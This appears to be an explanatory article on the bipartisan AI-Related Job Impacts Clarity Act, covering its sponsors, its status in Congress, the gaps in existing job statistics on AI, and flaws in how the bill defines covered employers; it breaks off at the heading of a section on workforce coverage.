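# The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act: the bipartisan Senate bill requiring employers to report AI's effect on jobs

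## What the bill proposes, who is behind it and where it stands

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (the Clarity Act) is a bill before the United States Congress that would require employers to tell the federal government how artificial intelligence is changing the number of people they employ. The employers it would cover, each called a "covered entity", are publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies that the Labor Department would choose later. Every quarter, they would report how many people in the United States they had laid off, hired, begun retraining or decided not to replace, counting only changes "substantially due to" AI. The bill calls each of these changes an "AI-related job impact". Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026.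 Neither has become law.

The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would give employers 30 days after the end of each quarter to report. They would also have to include their NAICS code, the standard North American code for an industry. The Labor Department would have 60 days after the quarter ends to publish a summary with the underlying data and send the summary to Congress. Every second quarter, it would add an analysis of the net effect. The bill would not stop employers from replacing workers with AI, tax them for doing so or require them to retrain anyone, so any benefit would depend on how people used the data.

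The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Labor Department's statistical agency, would collect and publish the reports and help decide which private companies must file them. Under the bill, the Secretary of Labor would carry out all the tasks it assigns to the Secretary through the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who runs the bureau. BLS already produces the monthly unemployment rate, the count of jobs on company payrolls and the consumer price index, largely by surveying households and businesses.

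Employers already report some layoffs to the government under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. The Act requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. They must notify the workers or their union, as well as state and local officials, so that workers have time to look for other jobs and the state can offer help. Employers do not have to give notice of small layoffs or decisions to leave a post empty, and federal law does not require WARN notices to mention AI.

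Some states have their own WARN laws, and California recently amended its law. From January 1, 2027, employers there must disclose in the layoff notice when AI or other automated technology caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to *California Amends Its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a summary by the employment law firm Littler Mendelson. Unlike any WARN law, the Clarity Act would require employers to report on a completed quarter, cover layoffs of any size, and count hires and retraining as well as job losses.

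### The bill's path through Congress

Hawley introduced the Senate bill, S. 3108, on November 5, 2025, with Warner as his cosponsor. Bloomberg Government's *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill* (2025), published the same day, noted that members of both parties had raised concerns about AI and the workplace. The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, signed on in January 2026, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, followed in March, according to PRIA's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a page from a bill-tracking service. The bill then had the support of two senators from each party.

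The House bill, H.R. 9352, dates from June 18, 2026, according to the official record of U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026). Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, sponsors it and leads it with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam. Moylan, the only Republican of the three, represents a territory, so he can sponsor bills and vote in committee but cannot vote on final passage in the House. The operative clauses in U.S. Congress' House text, as Horsford posted it, are the same as the Senate's, which helps because both chambers must pass identical wording before a bill can go to the president.

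Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It then goes to the committee that handles its subject, whose chair largely decides whether the committee takes it up. A bill that advances usually gets a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members propose changes and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get out of committee. In the Senate, supporters generally need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a final vote. Sponsors of a stalled bill sometimes try to attach it to a larger one that Congress can hardly avoid passing, such as the annual defense bill.

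The Clarity Act was still at the beginning of this process in the summer of 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists both versions as "Introduced". In late October, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* still included the bill among the proposals in Congress.

Steptoe's tracker lists one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with non-consensual sexual images. Two of the bills it tracks on AI and employment passed the House in January 2026, and both would help small businesses learn to use AI. Neither would put a new duty on private employers, which is the main thing the Clarity Act would do.

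The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had only one working week in mid-September before a break that ran past the November midterm elections. By December 5, about four weeks remained. A member can reintroduce the text of a lapsed bill in the next Congress, but it gets a new number, has to gather cosponsors again and starts over in committee.

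Bipartisan sponsorship may also count for less here than usual, because Hawley disagrees with much of his own party on AI. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, he called for making AI companies liable for harm their products cause. Many of his Republican colleagues have put more weight on staying competitive with China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Requiring employers to report numbers is much milder than making AI developers liable, and it might attract people who oppose liability, but it would still be a new federal requirement on business.

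### The sponsors' reasons

"Good policy starts with good data," Warner said in the announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). He wants to know which jobs AI is eliminating, which workers are getting retraining and where new openings are appearing. Hawley was more pessimistic, saying that AI is already replacing American workers and that experts project it could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

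The House sponsors differ in much the same way. In *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, 2026), Horsford says too many companies are using AI "as cover to push workers out". Jacobs says AI will transform the workforce, but nobody yet knows when, how or to what extent, and Congress needs the data before it can legislate well. Moylan wants reliable information on local economies, including Guam's. Jacobs's reasoning fits the bill best, because counting hires alongside layoffs helps show how AI affects employment, whether or not the effect is alarming. The title of Horsford's announcement overstates what the bill does, since a report filed after a quarter ends cannot protect workers from that quarter's layoffs.

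Hawley did not name his experts, but his range matches a forecast that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave to the news site Axios in 2025. According to CBS News, Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years; Hawley mentioned only the five-year figure. Amodei also warned that year that AI could soon replace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is impacting jobs*, by Maruccia, cites that warning alongside the senators' proposal.

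The forecast has not come true so far, as CBS News noted in October 2026. Unemployment did not reach that scale within one year, the early end of the forecast, but it still could by the five-year mark in 2030.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. Even ten times that number would be far below the 17 million people who would be out of work at 10% unemployment, given a US labor force of roughly 170 million. The tally leaves out posts that employers quietly left empty, and it relies on employers' own accounts of AI's role. Its growth is more worrying than its size, since the count is about 2.6 times the 54,694 recorded for the same months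 of 2025.

The case for the bill does not depend on Amodei's number being right. The quarterly reports would be most useful while serious people disagree about what is happening to jobs. There would be little reason to spend money on them if it were already certain that unemployment would reach 20%, or that AI would leave jobs alone.

### The argument in four premises

The sponsors have not set out their case step by step. Put in order, it needs four things to be true:

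1. Existing statistics do not show AI's effect on jobs.
2. Employers can tell which job changes AI caused.
3. Employers will report those changes accurately if the law requires them to.
4. The published figures will be good enough to guide policy, at an acceptable cost.

Warner said that the bill would "finally" provide a clear picture, which assumes that nobody has one now. The Challenger tally exists and economists have other ways of looking for AI's effects, but the official figures do not separate AI from the other reasons why jobs come and go. If they did, or if BLS could separate out AI's effect by adding a few questions to a survey it already runs, a separate quarterly filing would be hard to justify. The bill would allow the Labor Department to revise an existing BLS or Census Bureau survey instead and let employers meet their reporting duty by answering it.

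It can be hard for employers to tell which job changes AI caused. Suppose a company buys an AI system for customer service in the same quarter in which it loses its largest client, and then lays off 50 people. The company has to decide how many of those layoffs to report. The bill's only test is whether a job change is "substantially due to" AI, a phrase it does not define. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, examined six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026, including the Clarity Act. It identified whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI as a key open question.

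An employer may also know the answer and report a different one. If, as Horsford himself complains, companies are using AI as cover for cuts they wanted to make anyway ("AI washing"), some will presumably do the same in their reports to BLS, and the published count will be too high. Companies that fear a bad headline have the opposite motive, to blame the economy and report zero.

Audits and penalties can push a company to disclose what it knows about AI's effect on its jobs, but they can't help if the company has no way of working out that effect. Warner has also introduced a voluntary alternative, the Workforce Transparency Act, with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. It would let companies choose whether to share data on AI use, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*.

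According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), experts say the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work rather than mass unemployment. If they are right, the bill's counts of layoffs and hires could stay steady and miss changes in the content of millions of jobs. The count of people in retraining would capture some of these changes, but only where an employer had organized the training.

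The bill provides no direct appropriations, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, so BLS would have to find the money elsewhere. The tracker also lists a rival measure, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would authorize $53.5 million over five fiscal years for research, data collection and forecasts of AI's effect on work. The bills ask for different things, so the sums are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that at least one senator thinks collecting good data on this subject requires funding. Employers would also have to spend staff time on reporting four times a year.

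How accurate the figures need to be depends on their use. A government dividing retraining money among industries would need roughly correct figures for each industry. One that only wanted early warning of a sudden rise in layoffs could use much cruder figures, as long as the errors stayed about the same from quarter to quarter. If employers always overstated AI's role by a third, for example, the published total would be too high but would still double when the true number did. Errors that change over time are more worrying. If AI became a more respectable reason for cutting staff, more companies would cite it, and the total would rise even if AI were replacing no more people than before.

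## What existing statistics show about AI and jobs, and what they miss

The United States collects detailed job statistics, but most of them don't show why an employer added or cut jobs. Neither the monthly count of jobs on company payrolls nor the unemployment-insurance tax filings that BLS uses to correct it includes the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. BLS used to ask employers why they had made large layoffs, but it ended that program, Mass Layoff Statistics (MLS), in 2013.

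### What the main sources record

The existing survey closest to the bill is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Every month, BLS asks a sample of workplaces for six numbers: total employment, job openings, hires, quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, such as retirements. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026), a review for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, shows that the 2026 form has no field for the cause of a layoff. If one bank dismisses 200 people because a chatbot now answers its customers, and another dismisses 200 because it lost money on property loans, both report 200 under layoffs and discharges.

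Researchers looking for AI's effects also use the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, along with two Census Bureau surveys of businesses and the records of private payroll companies such as ADP.

| Source | Coverage | What it records | AI as a cause of job changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOLTS | Sample of workplaces, monthly | Openings, hires, quits, layoffs, other separations | No |
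| CPS | More than 65,000 households, monthly | Whether people have work, and in what occupation | No |
| Annual Business Survey | 300,000 to 850,000 businesses a year | AI use and its effects, in some years only | Direction of change, but no head count |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 1.2 million businesses in rotating panels, with results every two weeks | AI use, plus its effects in occasional supplements | Direction of change, but no head count |
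| ADP payroll records | Clients employing over 26 million workers | Each worker's employer, job title, age and base pay | No |

Only the two business surveys connect AI to jobs, and neither can be used to count layoffs. The Annual Business Survey is also slow. In the fall of 2024, the Census Bureau released answers about AI use in 2020–2022.

Adding AI questions to the CPS would let researchers compare the jobs and earnings of people who use AI with those of people who don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI’s Workforce Impacts* proposes asking each month whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. But workers often can't know why an employer let them go, and Goldschlag considers household surveys poorly suited to finding out. The CPS sample is also too small to follow narrow groups, such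 as programmers aged 22 to 25.

### What businesses tell the Census Bureau

The most detailed recent data come from AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, around 10% of those asked. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed the responses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that more than 95% of AI-using firms reported no change in total employment. Those that reported a change were split about equally between increases and decreases.

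In the same survey, 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented or enhanced a task that an employee performed, 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do, and 11% said they used it to introduce a new task. Firms could choose more than one answer. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% said they had replaced only a small number. Bonney and colleagues also give a figure of 91% for firms that use AI to augment tasks. This is compatible with the 44% figure if it leaves out firms that reported no effect on tasks, which would be about half of all AI users.

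These results are hard to reconcile with a wave of AI layoffs across American business in late 2025. They are weaker evidence about the number of jobs affected, because the 95% is a share of firms, not workers. If one company with 100,000 employees cut 5,000 jobs because of AI, and 99 shops with ten employees each changed nothing, 99% of firms would report no change. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. 18% of all firms used it, but the share rises to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment. Firms that used AI in more of their business functions were also more likely to report a decrease in employment. The Clarity Act would start with publicly traded companies, many of which are large, so it would first collect data from the kind of firms for which this survey's headline figure is least informative.

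The question also favors "no change". It offered three answers: AI had increased the business's total employment, decreased it or not changed it. Other questions on the same form allowed "do not know", but this one didn't, so a manager who was unsure probably chose "did not change". A company that replaced 30 clerks with 30 engineers because of AI would correctly choose the same answer, but under the Clarity Act it would report 30 layoffs and 30 hires.

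*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of businesses using AI in the older Annual Business Survey saw no change in their workforce, 10% saw an expansion and 6% a cut. Those answers mostly concern AI from before chatbots were common, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable, but reported cuts are rare in both.

Many executives expect AI to affect their firms more over the next three years than it has so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 90% said AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, but only about 40% expected none over the next three, according to Goldschlag's account of the results. If they are right, survey findings of little impact could soon be out of date, which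 is a reason to keep running the surveys.

### How wording changes the numbers

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any business function", and the share answering yes jumped from 10% to 17%. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question but had to answer yes to the new one.

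Very little of that jump can have been real growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the figure stayed between 17% and 20% over the following six months under the new wording. A reader of the published series without a note about the wording would have concluded that AI use had risen suddenly.

Estimates from different sources vary even more. Goldschlag found that 2025 estimates of the share of businesses using AI ranged from 9% to 78%. The highest comes from the executive survey, which included robotics and autonomous vehicles among AI-related technologies. In the same survey, 54% of US firms said they used language models to generate text.

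These surveys were designed to measure only whether a business used AI. The Clarity Act would also require employers to judge how AI had affected their workforce, so its figures would probably be even more sensitive to wording. If the Labor Department changed its guidance between two quarters, the reported number of AI layoffs could rise by half even if no more people lost their jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

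Researchers also look for AI's effects by comparing occupations, without asking employers. They rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, which they call its "exposure", and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the more exposed occupations.

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses ADP records from a fixed set of firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline result is that young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in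 the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass displacement in this sample.

The gap among young workers came from hiring. Separation rates fell for young people both in jobs exposed to AI and in unexposed jobs, and they fell at least as much in the exposed ones. A count of layoffs would therefore have missed the gap even if every employer had reported accurately. The Clarity Act's count of unfilled positions might catch some of it, but a firm that used to hire 40 graduates every summer and now hires 25 may not count the other 15 as unfilled positions.

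It is much less clear whether AI caused the gap. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and were already falling when ChatGPT came out. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment-insurance claims and found that the risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, then stabilized after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

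Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were on a different path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. They argue that the first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and that if the boom's end were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped there, in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed their estimate.

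In the study's main sample, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree reduced the difference to 9 points. It's hard to know which number to prefer. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's own effect.

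ADP's clients are also not typical of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew to about 13 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it grew to only 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services and disagreed most on education, health and public administration. Revisions to the government survey's population weights may explain some of that disagreement.

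Government records support part of the finding. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau data that match workers to employers and found that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries dropped right after ChatGPT's release. Their employment there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may have come from changes in monetary policy. The speed of the drop in hiring is puzzling. By late 2023, only about 4% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so few can have been replacing graduates with it a year earlier. Some might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, but employment records would not show that.

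Payroll records also miss people who start working for themselves. Palagashvili (2026), a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, made this point in *AI and the American Workforce*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee on July 29, 2026. Between early 2024 and early 2026, applications to start businesses that seemed unlikely to hire anyone rose by 26.8% in four AI-exposed sectors and fell by 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. She doesn't claim that AI caused the difference. But if AI did lead some people to freelance instead of taking a job, employers' reports under the Clarity Act would miss them too.

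AI is probably responsible for some of the weakness in hiring young people, since the gap is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it has kept widening. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of AI's share.

### Would the bill duplicate existing reports?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes the bill partly because the government already collects so much data on jobs. JOLTS tracks hires and layoffs, and employers report large layoffs in WARN notices. In *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion*, Kertai argues that another report would duplicate this data and burden companies. He adds that no law required anyone to track job losses from earlier waves of automation.

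The first part of Kertai's argument is wrong about what the data contain. JOLTS would include AI layoffs in its total but wouldn't identify them. Federal WARN notices don't have to give AI as a reason, and California's new rule will apply only in that state. Kertai himself wants the Census Bureau to put better AI questions in its business surveys, which suggests the existing data aren't good enough. His point about earlier automation is true, but it may be a reason to regret the missing records.

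The Labor Department agrees there is a gap. "The government does not have the data," acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said in August 2026 in explaining why his department had asked technology companies to share theirs, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Sonderling doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the need to track them.

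Kertai's complaint is a stronger argument against a new filing if BLS could change an existing one instead. Warner and Hawley themselves sought such a change in March 2026, when they led a group of senators who asked BLS to have JOLTS count the hires, vacancies and layoffs that stem directly from an employer's use of AI (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The Labor Department told FedScoop that it was reviewing the request.

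A revised JOLTS would provide monthly data and cover private companies that the Clarity Act would leave out unless the Labor Department chose to include them. Its main weakness is that many employers don't answer BLS surveys, and response rates have been falling. Because JOLTS samples workplaces, it also couldn't show what a particular large company did. Employers would still have to judge which job changes AI caused, which is the hardest part of the bill.

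Goldschlag supports adding such questions but expects the answers to get worse with time. In the first months after a company adopts AI, a manager may be able to see what it replaced. Three years later, the company may have bought other software, reorganized its departments and changed what it sells, partly because of AI. If it then employs fewer people, there may be no sensible way to divide the job losses among those causes.

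The sponsors' first premise is therefore correct. No national statistic counts the jobs that employers cut, added or left empty because of AI, although new questions in existing surveys could fill part of the gap.

### Linking surveys to hiring and wage records

Palagashvili recommended a method that would not require employers to name a cause. Employers already file wage records with their states for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau combines these in a database called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics. She wants Congress to have that database securely linked to businesses' survey answers about AI. The rival PREPARE Act would add AI questions to the surveys, but she wants it to also connect the answers to data on hiring, separations and earnings.

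Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, before and after the first group adopted it. If hiring fell by 8% at the AI users and by 5% at the others, the 5% would reflect conditions affecting both groups, such as high interest rates, and the remaining 3 points would be the estimate of AI's effect. A company that wanted to blame AI for its layoffs, or hide AI's role in them, would have much less influence on the result, because the hiring figures would come from records it had to file anyway.

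*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark to government employment records. The latest survey round, in late 2024, included 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The study found no effect on the earnings or hours of people who used chatbots, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at employers that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Without the link to adoption, this decline would have looked like evidence that AI was replacing young workers. But the data end in December 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

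In the United States, Chequer and colleagues have linked the Annual Business Survey to workers' tax records. After firms adopted AI, wages grew 2 to 3% more for their most exposed workers than for colleagues in less exposed jobs, and the exposed workers were no more likely to show signs of a layoff. But at shrinking firms, exposed workers' wage growth was about 6 to 7 percentage points lower. The study covers firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, so it doesn't measure the effects of today's systems, but it shows that linking the survey to tax records is practical. The researchers are preparing a version that uses the faster business survey and covers firms that adopted chatbots.

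The comparison can mislead, mainly because firms don't adopt AI at random. A growing company may buy AI because it can't hire fast enough, which would make AI look good for jobs, while AI would look bad if a struggling company bought it to save money and was also cutting staff for other reasons. Checking that the two groups had similar trends beforehand helps, but it can't rule out some other change that happened when firms adopted AI.

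AI can also affect firms that don't use it. If a translation agency adopts AI, halves its prices and takes its competitors' customers, the competitors may lay people off, while the agency's own staff might grow. Comparing the agency with its competitors would then suggest that AI creates jobs, even if the industry as a whole had lost them. The Clarity Act could miss these layoffs too, because a competitor might report only that it had lost business.

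Even dividing firms into users and non-users is difficult. At Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them, about 40% of workers had used one on the job. Current US wage records also lack occupations in most states, so researchers could see that a company was hiring less, but not whether it was hiring fewer programmers or fewer janitors. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from tax returns or having more states collect them, as Washington does. The Census Bureau also publishes its figures from these wage records about three quarters late, while the Clarity Act would give the Labor Department 60 days. As AI spreads, fewer firms without it will be left for comparison.

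## Which employers would have to report

The Clarity Act relies on employers to report their own job changes, so its figures would leave out every employer that does not have to file. The Senate bill would cover publicly traded companies and federal agencies immediately. It would cover private companies only if the Secretary of Labor includes them through regulations, due within 180 days of enactment.

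The bill sets no start date, so the reporting requirement would presumably take effect when the president signed it. If that happened on February 10, listed companies would have to file their first report by April 30 and their second by July 30, but the regulations on private companies would not be due until August 9.

### Small listed companies and large private ones

The bill sets no minimum size for listed companies, unlike layoff-notice laws, which have thresholds such as New York's 50 employees. A listed drug developer with 20 employees would have to report if it replaced one of them with AI. H-E-B, a family-owned Texas supermarket chain with more than 100,000 workers, would not have to report until the regulations came out, and perhaps not then. News coverage nevertheless usually presents the bill as one for big business. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) said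 it would apply to "major companies", a phrase CBS News and the Office of Rep. Steven Horsford have also used.

Many listed companies are tiny. In 2023, 4,185 US companies had ordinary shares on a national exchange, and 228 of those were shell companies with little or no business, according to *Counts of Reporting Issuers Subject to the Securities Act of 1933* (2025), by Ivanov, Pessin and Sheen, economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, allows smaller companies to disclose less about their finances and executive pay, and 3,339 of the 8,351 entities that filed annual reports that year qualified. The Clarity Act makes no such allowance for small listed companies. Reporting should be easy for a company with 20 employees, since its managers probably know why each person left, but they would still have to think about it every quarter.

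Because the test is stock-market listing, a company's duty to report can also change when its workforce has not. SpaceX raised $86.2 billion when it went public in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Research Quarterly* (2026), published by the securities industry trade association SIFMA. Had the bill been law, SpaceX would have gone from waiting for the regulations to reporting immediately. Conversely, a large listed employer could drop out if investors took it private, and the national count of AI layoffs might fall for that reason alone. BLS could account for such changes by also publishing totals for a fixed group of companies, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with payroll records.

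### How the Labor Department would choose private companies

The bill tells the Secretary to consult the SEC and the Secretary of the Treasury and then to identify categories of private companies that matter because of their workforce, their estimated value or their effect on regional or national employment. In drawing up those categories, the Secretary must consider thresholds such as:

- the number of employees
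- annual revenue
- the industry, by NAICS code

The regulations must also keep the reporting requirements proportionate to a company's "size and capacity" and set up procedures to protect confidential data.

This leaves the Secretary wide discretion. Thresholds of 500 and 50,000 employees would both seem to meet the requirements, though they would produce very different statistics. It is less clear whether the Secretary could exclude all private companies. The bill says the regulations "shall" identify categories for inclusion, and the better reading is that there must be at least one, although the regulations also determine "the extent to which" such companies must report, which could in principle be zero. Even if at least one category is required, a Secretary who disliked the program could choose a very narrow one.

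If the Secretary, for the sake of proportionality, let a private company with 2,000 employees report once a year, or report layoffs but not retraining, BLS could not simply add that company's figures to those of listed companies. The quarterly total would mix employers that had answered every question with others that had answered only some.

The 180-day deadline is also tight. The Secretary would have to publish a proposal, give the public time to comment, consider the comments and issue a final version. Federal agencies often take more than a year to do this, and the bill sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Listed companies might therefore be the only businesses in the data for the first year or two.

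### The definition borrowed from a restaurant fund

The bill uses the definition of "publicly-traded company" in section 5003(a) of the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021. The term there means an entity that is majority owned or controlled by an issuer (roughly, a company that sells shares or bonds to investors) with securities on a national exchange. Congress included the definition to keep listed companies from claiming pandemic relief money meant for restaurants.

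Read literally, that wording covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not the listed company itself. Suppose a listed retailer employs 5,000 people at its headquarters, and its subsidiary employs 60,000 in stores. Only the subsidiary would have to report, unless another listed company controlled the parent. The Secretary also couldn't add the parent by regulation, because the bill's definition of a private company excludes any company with listed securities.

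The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this. Excluding listed companies from the private category makes sense only if the drafters believed they had already covered them. The employment law firm Jackson Lewis takes the bill to apply to publicly traded companies in the ordinary sense, and lawyers seem to have understood the restaurant fund the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Restaurant Revitalization Fund FAQs* (2021), a law firm's guide for applicants, lists being publicly traded among the things that disqualified a business. The wording did little harm there because the fund also excluded any business with more than 20 locations, which would have ruled out most listed chains.

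Courts usually apply a statutory definition as written, even where it departs from the term's everyday meaning, so a listed company that did not want to report would have a serious argument, though a court might instead follow the bill's evident purpose. Congress could remove the problem with a few words, as it did in a grant program for theaters and music venues, where the U.S. Code excludes both listed issuers and the businesses they own or control.

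The borrowed definition could also cause double counting. Each subsidiary that a listed company controls is itself a covered entity, and the bill has no rule for filing as a group. If a subsidiary reported 300 layoffs and its parent included the same 300 in a figure for the whole group, the national total would count them twice. The bill requires employers to report people laid off "by the covered entity", which suggests that each company should count only its own employees. The Labor Department would need to make that explicit or tell each group to file once.

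The word "controlled" may cover companies that most people would call private. Blackstone and KKR are listed investment firms whose funds own majority stakes in many unlisted businesses. If the firm controls the fund and the fund controls the business, the business arguably has to report from the start, while a founder-owned competitor waits for the regulations. The bill does not define control, so it is hard to tell how many companies this would affect.

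### Employers that the definitions miss or handle oddly

Publix, a Florida-based supermarket chain with more than 250,000 workers, appears to fit neither the bill's definition of a publicly traded company nor that of a private one. It is not publicly traded because no exchange lists its shares, which belong mostly to its employees and founding family. The private-company definition also excludes any company that must file reports with the SEC. As Ivanov and colleagues explain, an unlisted company generally has to file once it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 shareholders, and Publix does file. On a plain reading, Publix would never have to report under the Clarity Act, and the Secretary would have no power to add it. Its listed competitor Kroger would have to report at once, and H-E-B could be required to later.

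Few other companies in this position are likely to be as large. Ivanov and colleagues could not match 2,437 of the 8,351 filers in 2023 to an exchange listing. Of those, 768 were entities set up to issue securities backed by assets such as car loans, and they have essentially no staff. The remaining 1,669 are an upper limit on the gap, because some had probably lost their listing during the year and others are likely to be subsidiaries that had sold bonds and whose parent companies are listed. Congress could again fix this easily by deleting the condition about SEC filings.

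Foreign companies are easier to classify. Toyota has securities on the New York Stock Exchange, so its American subsidiaries fit the borrowed definition. They would report job changes at their US factories but not in Japan, because the bill counts only effects in the United States and its territories. BMW has no New York listing, so its car factory in South Carolina would report only if the regulations included it.

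A nonprofit hospital has no shares to list, so it would not report at first. The Secretary could add it only if it counts as a "business entity", a term the bill does not define. The Secretary could reasonably treat it as a business because it charges for its services and buys supplies from other states, but the hospital could reply that a charity is not a business in the ordinary sense. HCA Healthcare, a listed hospital chain, would have to report either way, so if nonprofits were left out, AI could appear to affect jobs only at for-profit hospitals.

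The bill does not cover state governments. It borrows its definition of an agency from a law on federal administrative procedure, which defines an agency as an authority of the US government and excludes Congress, the federal courts and the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia. The Social Security Administration would therefore have to report if AI replaced its claims clerks, but a state welfare office that did the same would not. The Secretary could not extend the requirement to states, because they are not business entities either. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 19.6 million state and local government jobs in March 2023, including those of public school teachers.

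The Postal Service, a federal employer with roughly 600,000 workers, may not have to report. A separate law exempts it from many federal statutes on employees and from the chapter that defines an agency. It might report anyway, but the bill would be clearer if it named the Postal Service.

When AI replaces agency workers, their layoffs may go unreported or be recorded under staffing rather than the client's industry. Suppose a listed bank replaces 80 call-center workers from a staffing agency with a chatbot and ends the contract, and the agency then lays them off. The bank has not laid off anyone, but the agency, if it is listed as ManpowerGroup is, would seem to owe a report, because the bill requires that AI replaced the workers' functions and does not specify whose AI. However, the agency may know only that the client ended the contract. If it did report the layoffs, it would probably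 use the NAICS code for staffing services, so the data would not show that the jobs had disappeared from banking. If the agency were private, nobody would report the layoffs until the regulations required the agency to.

### How much of the workforce the bill would cover

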